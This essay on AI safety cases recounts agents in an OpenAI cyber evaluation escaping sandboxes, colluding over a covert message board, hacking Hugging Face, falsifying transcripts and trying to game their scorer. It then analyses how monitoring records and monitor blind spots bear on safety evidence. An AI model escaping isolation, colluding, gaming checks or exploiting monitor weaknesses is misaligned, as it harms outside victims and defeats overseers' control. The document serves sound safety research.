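OpenAI's incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. For safety, it relied instead on sandboxes to keep agents off the internet and to isolate agents in separate runs from one another.

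Probably no published safety argument covered this work. The process in OpenAI's governance framework applies to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, but the main model here was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that isolation had failed well before the attack. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what followed as a series of warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

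| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
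| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |

Early on 8 July, agents regained internet access. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents found another in about a day. The repair had the same weakness as a jailbreak patch that hasn't been tested against variants, although here the attackers were already inside the system.

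### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production server processes at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. They also obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The research prototype did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

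Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. They include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

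The agents' cooperation matters for control evidence. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. An agent that had doubts about attacking an outside company went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. If Larch's red team had played one misbehaving agent at a time, its results would be weak evidence about hundreds of agents that share discoveries.

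### Detection and shutdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned later activity inside its own infrastructure. At 14:43 the agents stole credentials, which they used to read 956 stored secrets. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

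Finding every copy of the models took longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads from the prototype's family had been shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A safety case that relies on withdrawing a model therefore needs an up-to-date list of where the model is running.

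### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. One reason was the attack, and another was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework.

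The biggest change to oversight was that monitors now cover more activity. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning, and many training runs, but it had not turned these monitors on for the evaluations in this incident. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

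In the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. That is expensive, but reading only 0.2% of some traffic, as Anthropic did, risks missing problems.

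OpenAI also set time limits. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under those limits, staff responding to the 12:03 alert on 19 July would have paused the evaluation by about 13:00, well before the agents read the secrets.

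The default to pause may matter more than speed. On 27 June and 5 July, people at OpenAI knew something was wrong but decided to continue or to restart after a quick repair, so a faster alarm would not have changed their decisions. Requiring staff to pause unless they can show the alarm is false puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as a safety case does. The rule will be hard to keep if most alarms turn out to be false, because each pause delays expensive research.

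### Who tested the repairs

OpenAI did most of the published testing itself. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had first improved the safeguards on the kind of behaviour being tested, as it had before its earlier replay test. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that surround its models in products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. That supports a claim about products more than a claim about research, where OpenAI often runs models without those instructions and software.

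OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes using the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not give the number of tests, so it is unclear how strong the evidence from Astra's result is. By the rule of three, if Astra made no attempts in 30 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September.

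The outside investigation covered much less than the repairs did. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out the narrow date range. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say any important removals are marked. Platformer fairly points out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish this much detail.

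Wijk and colleagues report that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the one in the transcripts. A safety case that relies on the logs would have to show that they do, because every estimate of a miss rate depends on the monitor reading what the agent actually did.

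The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and allow independent investigation of the causes of the worst ones. In October, METR reported a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which is the closest thing to an outside retest of the company's repairs.

### September

Even after the repairs, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would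 resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

A week or so later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its predecessor had not tried to go out of bounds in the tests that OpenAI built from the Hugging Face attack. That result did not hold for the new version, but OpenAI caught the change before release.

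### A safety case for a training run

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should need a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would require a safety argument at an earlier stage than a deployment case like Larch's does. A deployment case covers use by subscribers and the developer's engineers, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation and the September incident happened during training.

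A safety case for the ExploitGym runs might have included these claims:

- The sandbox keeps agents off the internet. This was false by 26 May.
- Agents in separate runs cannot communicate. This was false by mid-May.
- A monitor reads what the agents do. OpenAI had not applied its reasoning monitors to these evaluations.
- Staff who discover a violation will stop the run. On 27 June they let it continue.
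- An agent with an impossible task will give up safely. Many instead looked for ways to cheat.

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI had no written list of events that would require staff to reopen the safety case. If it had, and the list had included a breach of either isolation claim, staff would have had to reopen the case in May, more than six weeks before the attack. Staff could still have ignored the list, but the internal team that saw forbidden internet access in May would have known which claim it had disproved and whom to tell.

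OpenAI has since built parts of such a process. It had introduced internal safety cases by November, and it also describes an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before wider internal use. OpenAI repeats its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it still decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### Comparing the two incidents

| | Fable 5 | OpenAI's agents |
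|---|---|---|
| Who found the problem | Researchers at Amazon | Hugging Face noticed the break-in, and OpenAI's own alert led to the connection |
| Time to discovery | No more than three days after release | Nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face to the connection with OpenAI, and almost two months from the first internal sighting |
| Containment | Anthropic cut off all users after the directive | OpenAI began stopping the runs over five hours after its alert, and found the last known version of the model family ten days later |
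| Time to resume | 19 days | A two-week pause for some training, and 39 days from the connection to the restart of the largest run |
| Assumption that failed | The classifiers block exploit development | Isolation holds, and staff stop a run when it does not |
| Outside testing | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour, and later tested the internal monitoring |

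In both incidents, people outside the company found the problem first. Anthropic was lucky that its problem was found by Amazon researchers, who had no wish to attack anyone. OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim. A developer that counts only its own alerts would have recorded neither discovery, so the reporting channels that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want are part of detection as well as a courtesy to researchers.

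The responses were badly out of proportion to the harm. Fable 5 produced results that older models could match, yet hundreds of millions of people lost access to it within three days of release. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company after OpenAI had seen serious warning signs and restarted the evaluations. The responses differed partly because Fable 5 was a public product and OpenAI's prototype was not. But the government also acted on Fable 5 without an agreed measure of severity, and OpenAI's on-call staff judged their incident without clear rules for escalating it. Anthropic's scale would not have helped OpenAI much, because it grades what a jailbreak gives to a human attacker, and none was involved here.

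## Whether a clean monitoring record is evidence of safety

OpenAI's reasoning monitors raised no alarm about the ExploitGym runs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but this was no evidence of safety, because nobody had switched the monitors on for those runs. If a working monitor read everything Larch did for six months and reviewers confirmed no serious harm, that record would be some evidence of safety. Its strength would depend mainly on how likely the developer was to notice harm if there had been any.

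A record is "clean" here if reviewers confirmed none of the serious harms that the safety case covers. They may still confirm minor harmful actions every day, among thousands of false flags.

### One monitor with two uses

Monitoring can support a safety case in two ways. It limits harm, because the developer can block a harmful action or end a lapse sooner, and it provides data for estimating how often harm occurs. Data that arrives a week late is still useful for that estimate, but a safeguard has to work in time to limit the harm. A monitor can also succeed as a safeguard while its data weakens the safety case. If Larch's monitor stopped 40 serious attempts in March, the safeguard worked 40 times, but serious attempts may be far more common than the safety case assumed.

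Mistakes about the monitor's detection rate do more damage when the developer uses the monitor both to stop attempts and to estimate how many there were. Suppose reviewers confirm six serious attempts in a month, all caught in time to stop them, and the developer believes the monitor detects 90% of such attempts. The developer concludes that there were about 6.7 attempts and that 0.7 succeeded. If the monitor actually detects only 30%, there were 20 attempts and 14 succeeded. The developer overestimated the detection rate by a factor of three but underestimated the number of successful attempts by a factor of 21, because the same error affected the estimates of both the number of attempts and the share that succeeded.

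Blocking also makes the data harder to interpret. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that if a car's safety monitor brakes and no accident follows, this does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention. Larch's developer could similarly rerun a blocked action in a copy of the environment, with dummy systems as targets.

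### What a quiet month is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a quiet month should change the developer's mind. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that Larch's safeguards have a serious flaw. A flaw would cause an average of five harmful events a month, at random times, and without a flaw there would be none. Let d be the probability that the developer detects any one event. If there is a flaw, the number of detected events follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5d, so the probability of detecting none is e^(−5d). The probability of a flaw after a quiet month is therefore

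0.2e^(−5d) / (0.2e^(−5d) + 0.8)

With d at 0.9, this is about 0.3%. With d at 0.1, it is about 13%, so the developer has learned very little.

The value of d covers the whole process from the monitor's flag to the reviewer's verdict, so a monitor that flags 90% of harmful events can support very different conclusions depending on how reviewers judge what it flags.

| How the developer looks for harm | d | Probability of a flaw after a quiet month |
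|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags 90% and reviewers read every flag | 0.9 | 0.3% |
| Same monitor, but reviewers reach only two-thirds of the real flags | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| A weak monitor, with every flag read | 0.1 | 13% |
| The 90% monitor, but reviewers pick 5% of the flags at random | 0.045 | 17% |
| The monitor is off | 0 | 20% |

Even an excellent monitor cannot detect a flaw that has not caused harm. The flaw might be a jailbreak that nobody has thought of, or a weakness that matters only when a subscriber connects Larch to a particular kind of database. If the conditions that trigger the flaw have not arisen, the month would have been quiet whether or not the flaw exists, so the probability that it exists stays at 20%. If there was a 30% chance that the conditions would arise during the month, the probability falls only to about 15%, even with d at 0.9.

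The starting figure of 20% needs support too. One formula for estimating it comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If the safeguards on three earlier models had held up, the formula would give a 20% chance of a flaw in Larch's. The formula assumes that each new product is like the old ones, which Littlewood and Strigini think is probably optimistic. That assumption is especially doubtful for a model that can do things its predecessors could not.

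### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem when software took over the controls of aircraft. Civil aviation rules asked for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program would have to run without failing before anyone could believe such a figure. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown average rate. For an observer with no prior knowledge of that rate, the probability that a program with t₀ clean hours behind it will run for another t hours without failing is

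t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one-half, so after one clean year the observer has only an even chance of seeing another. The observer would need nine clean years to be 90% confident that the tenth will be clean. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

An observer with good reasons to trust the program can start from a stronger belief in its reliability, but a clean record then adds little to that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance of a million hours without failure, but the testers can run the program for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe the program meets the goal before they begin testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of this belief, including good development methods, mathematical proofs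 and experience with similar products, and concluded that all of them together would help only somewhat.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Showing by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would require running one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years. They also considered whether engineers could instead extrapolate from the record of bugs they had already fixed. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

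Operating experience can still be useful despite these results. Both papers concern extremely low failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini say that predictions for more modest rates are often accurate. Larch takes 3.65 billion actions a year, so its developer could establish quite a low rate of harm per action if it detected harm reliably. But if the safety case allows a 10⁻⁷ probability of catastrophe per year, the 3/H rule would require 30 million clean years.

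Larch's many copies also provide less evidence of safety than the number of actions suggests. Ten thousand copies running for a year face a wide variety of tasks, but only one year of new attack techniques. When somebody publishes an effective jailbreak, it works on all the copies on the same day.

### Building confidence from safe operation

Later work in this field asks a more practical question, which is how much use a developer can justify next. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, start from the possibility that a safety argument is simply wrong. Let p be the probability that it is right, q₁ the accident probability it claims for each use, and q₂ the worst plausible accident probability if it is wrong. A cautious estimate of the probability of an accident on the next use is

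p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₂

In their example, an assessor is 99% sure of a claim of one in a billion, and thinks the true figure could be one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. Together these give a risk of about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times worse than the claim. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt, so proving an even lower q₁ with the same confidence would hardly help. Larch's developer would gain more from having outsiders search the argument for mistakes than from claiming a smaller number.

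Safe operation gradually reduces this risk. The 2024 paper uses a method from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) to consider an assessor who is 80% confident in a claimed accident rate of one in 100,000 uses. Because of the 20% doubt, the assessor needs 1,000 accident-free uses to believe even a bound of one in 10,000. By then, most of the remaining risk comes from flaws that would cause an accident about once in 1,000 uses, because a much worse flaw would probably have caused an accident already and a much milder one would add less risk.

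A fallback claim can lower the estimated risk before any monitoring record exists. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) suggests working out what the developer could still claim if its main argument failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the main argument is wrong, and that each use would then have a one in 100 chance of causing an accident. The risk per use is about one in 1,000. If other evidence showed that the chance of an accident would be at most one in 10,000 even if the main argument were wrong, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000. For Larch, the main claim might be that the guard stops attacks, and the fallback that subscribers' sessions cannot reach anything outside their own code.

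*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. If a small fleet drives without accidents, that record justifies a somewhat larger fleet, and so on. At each stage, the developer calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving the fleet can do before the probability of an accident reaches an agreed limit. A larger fleet does that much driving in fewer months.

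Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows how growth in usage weakens a clean record as evidence. If Larch's usage stays constant, nine clean months give a 90% chance of a clean tenth. If usage doubles every month, the next month's usage always exceeds all the usage so far, so the chance of another clean month never reaches 50%, however long the record. The formula doesn't account for other reasons to trust Larch, but a clean record with a small group of users is weak support for a sudden release to millions.

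### What changes with attackers and updates

The calculations for cars assume that each use has the same probability of an accident and that accidents are independent. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. It is much less reasonable for Larch's misuse branch because attackers, unlike bad weather, look for the requests on which a guard fails and repeat whatever works. A record from before anyone found a jailbreak is therefore almost no evidence about the rate of harm afterwards. It can still support the narrower claim that attacks already in circulation are not getting through.

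The theory probably applies better to accidental misbehaviour inside the company, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because those mistakes come from ordinary work and next month's work will resemble this month's. The theory applies poorly to a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity to misbehave.

After an update or other change, most safety arguments either count the old record in full or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how to give it partial weight. In its example, a car has driven safely through autumn and winter and is about to drive in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of the driving instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new season, the assessor can conservatively be 84%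 confident that the probability of failure is below one in 1,000 per scenario. Including 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises that confidence to about 90%. The 1,000 old scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 more new ones would, and further old scenarios would add less and less.

The car itself does not change in this example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Larch's case would usually be harder, because an update that makes it more capable may also make its failures more harmful. If, for illustration, each monthly update left the earlier evidence with 12% of its previous weight, a year of clean months would be worth about 1.14 clean months on the current version. The real percentage would depend on what the update changed.

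Repairs are also updates, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and could make the program worse by any amount. They think only a long run of the repaired program without a failure can give confidence in the fix. They also cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a stage where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

### When silence means blindness

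The Bayesian example treated d as known. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that Larch's monitor is blind to the kind of harm in question, perhaps because it never receives the relevant logs. With the 20% prior, the probability of a flaw then never falls below about 1.2%, however many quiet months pass. The probability that the monitor is blind also rises slightly, from 5% to about 6%, because a blind monitor stays quiet whether or not there is a flaw.

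Confirmed events can therefore make a record more convincing. If the monitor caught a single serious attempt, that would show it can detect at least some of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports a related result for tests whose results may depend on one another. In some of its examples for self-driving cars, observing some failures lets confidence in a safety bound keep growing towards certainty. A long run without failures could be one lucky streak, whereas occasional failures give some indication of how the system fails. For Larch, a record with two small incidents that staff found quickly might deserve more trust than an empty one from an untested monitor.

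The record also has to contain enough detail. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. A log that gave only the total of four errors would not show how many were misses. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious. They want each entry to include the software version, the conditions and the input, and they want somebody to judge the right answer without relying on the monitor's score. Their calculations assume that these judgements are correct, which is a strong assumption for Larch, where two reviewers may disagree about whether a piece of code is a security test or a weapon.

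A monitor can also get worse over time, which makes the record look better. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If ten serious events occur every month and d falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after an update, reviewers will confirm five a month instead of nine, which would look like a 44% improvement in safety. Declining monitorability is a defeater for any claim that relies on the record, and if the monitor is also a safeguard, it weakens the claim that the safeguard works. Repeating the planted tests after each update would reveal the decline, though the old record would still be evidence about the old model.

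### Models that behave when watched

A model might misbehave only when it believes nobody is monitoring it. This is plausible because AISI found that Sol sometimes showed signs of knowing that it was in a test, although using that knowledge to hide misbehaviour would be a large further step.

A monitor that discourages bad behaviour succeeds as a safeguard, but its clean record would be misleading as data because it would apply only to sessions that the model thought someone was watching. Larch's developer could reasonably use the record to justify continuing the same monitoring, but not to justify reducing it or letting Larch work on a computing cluster where the monitor does not run.

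The developer can partly test for this by giving Larch tempting opportunities to misbehave in sessions that appear unmonitored and comparing the results with ordinary sessions. It can also choose which sessions to sample in a way Larch cannot predict. Neither measure is conclusive, since a sufficiently perceptive model might recognise the staged sessions too. Monitoring all sessions would be better, as long as the monitor can interpret them correctly.

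### Weaknesses that the monitor shares

The harmful requests that get past Larch's guard are not a random sample. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. The same is likely true of a guard and a monitor, especially if both are language models.

Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognise. The guard lets through 20% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest, while the monitor misses 50% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. In a test on all kinds of harmful requests, the monitor would miss 5.9%. But about 96% of the requests that get past the guard are hard ones, so the monitor would miss 48% of what the guard lets through. A developer that used the test's 94% detection rate in Bayes' rule, instead of 52%, would greatly overestimate how strongly a month without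 alerts supports safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about AI models that both predict the results of actions and judge them, since shared training data can make both jobs fail together.

Butler and Finelli show how hard it can be to rule out correlated failures. If two programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. They might instead fail together once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably still pass without a joint failure. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

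Larch's developer has an easier problem because its monitor's miss rate is measured in percent rather than billionths. Running a few hundred of the guard's misses through the monitor should reveal any shared weakness large enough to change the monthly calculation, but the developer has to repeat the test when Larch changes. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody can estimate how effective a self-driving car's safety monitor is without considering the particular vehicle it monitors.

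### Catastrophes with no history

The safety case sets a limit on the risk of a catastrophe that has probably never happened, so the count of past catastrophes is zero for both safe and unsafe systems. Developers can instead count smaller events that might lead to one. Suppose Larch's reviewers confirm ten cases a year in which somebody gets substantial help with a serious cyberattack. If one such case in a million led to a catastrophe, the risk would be 10⁻⁵ per year, a hundred times the limit. Reviewers can count the cases from the monitoring record, but they cannot use it to tell whether one in a million or one in a hundred million would lead to a catastrophe.

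Some routes to catastrophe may also produce no serious events to count. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes "precursor pathways", in which today's model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, or staff might rely on it too much and stop checking. Larch could have a clean record for its entire year while the risk from its successor grew.

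The monitoring record can support claims about how well the monitor works and how often lesser harms occur, but the claim about catastrophe needs other support. Littlewood and Strigini describe one way to provide it by designing the surrounding system so that safety depends less on the software. British nuclear guidance at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 demands, whatever its makers claimed, and plants had separate safety mechanisms. For Larch, such mechanisms might be network limits and human approval for the most dangerous actions.

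### Testing before release still matters

A developer could use a promise to monitor and respond as an excuse for releasing a poorly tested product. It might argue that any flaw will soon appear in the monitoring record, so it doesn't need to spend another two months looking. Such a promise would suit what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", meaning safety cases that merely confirm a decision somebody has already made.

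Monitoring after release does not justify hurried testing before it. Suppose a flaw would cause an average of five harmful events a month, and the chance of a flaw is 20% after thorough testing and 60% after hurried testing. The expected number of harmful events in the first month is then one with thorough testing and three with hurried testing, and users and bystanders suffer them before the developer has any monitoring record. If the monitor has a probability d = 0.1 of detecting each event and detects none that month, Bayes' rule gives a 13% probability of a flaw in the thoroughly tested product and 48% in the other. A good monitor narrows this gap a great deal, but it also has to be tested before release.

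Evidence from before release also makes later experience more valuable. According to Bishop and colleagues, a classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that self-driving cars are as safe as the average American driver. If earlier evidence already gives 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than that driver, 69 million miles are enough. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that some of this prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not depend on machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A fixed rule that prevents Larch from opening certain network connections would be one such subsystem.

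### When the record deserves weight

A reviewer could reasonably give weight to Larch's clean record under these conditions:

- The developer has measured the miss rate recently, on serious events and with the reviewers included, and uses the pessimistic end of the estimate.
- There has been enough exposure for silence to be surprising. If a flaw would cause λ events a month, the 3/H rule implies a wait of at least 3/(λd) months. For a flaw that causes five events a month, this is 20 days with d at 0.9 and six months with d at 0.1. For a flaw that causes one event a year, it is over three years even with the better monitor.
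- The versions are stable. The waiting period starts again after any change to Larch, its tools, its guard or its monitor that could plausibly matter, unless the developer can show how much of the old evidence still applies.
- Somebody checks the record independently. If outsiders report ten serious events and the monitor had already found six of them, d is very roughly 60%. This could still be too high, because the events that outsiders notice may also be the easiest for the monitor to find.
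- The developer can catch the harm before it is irreversible. A monitor that detects attempts to copy Larch's weights only after the copy has left the company could produce a clean record for years, and the first entry in it would come too late.
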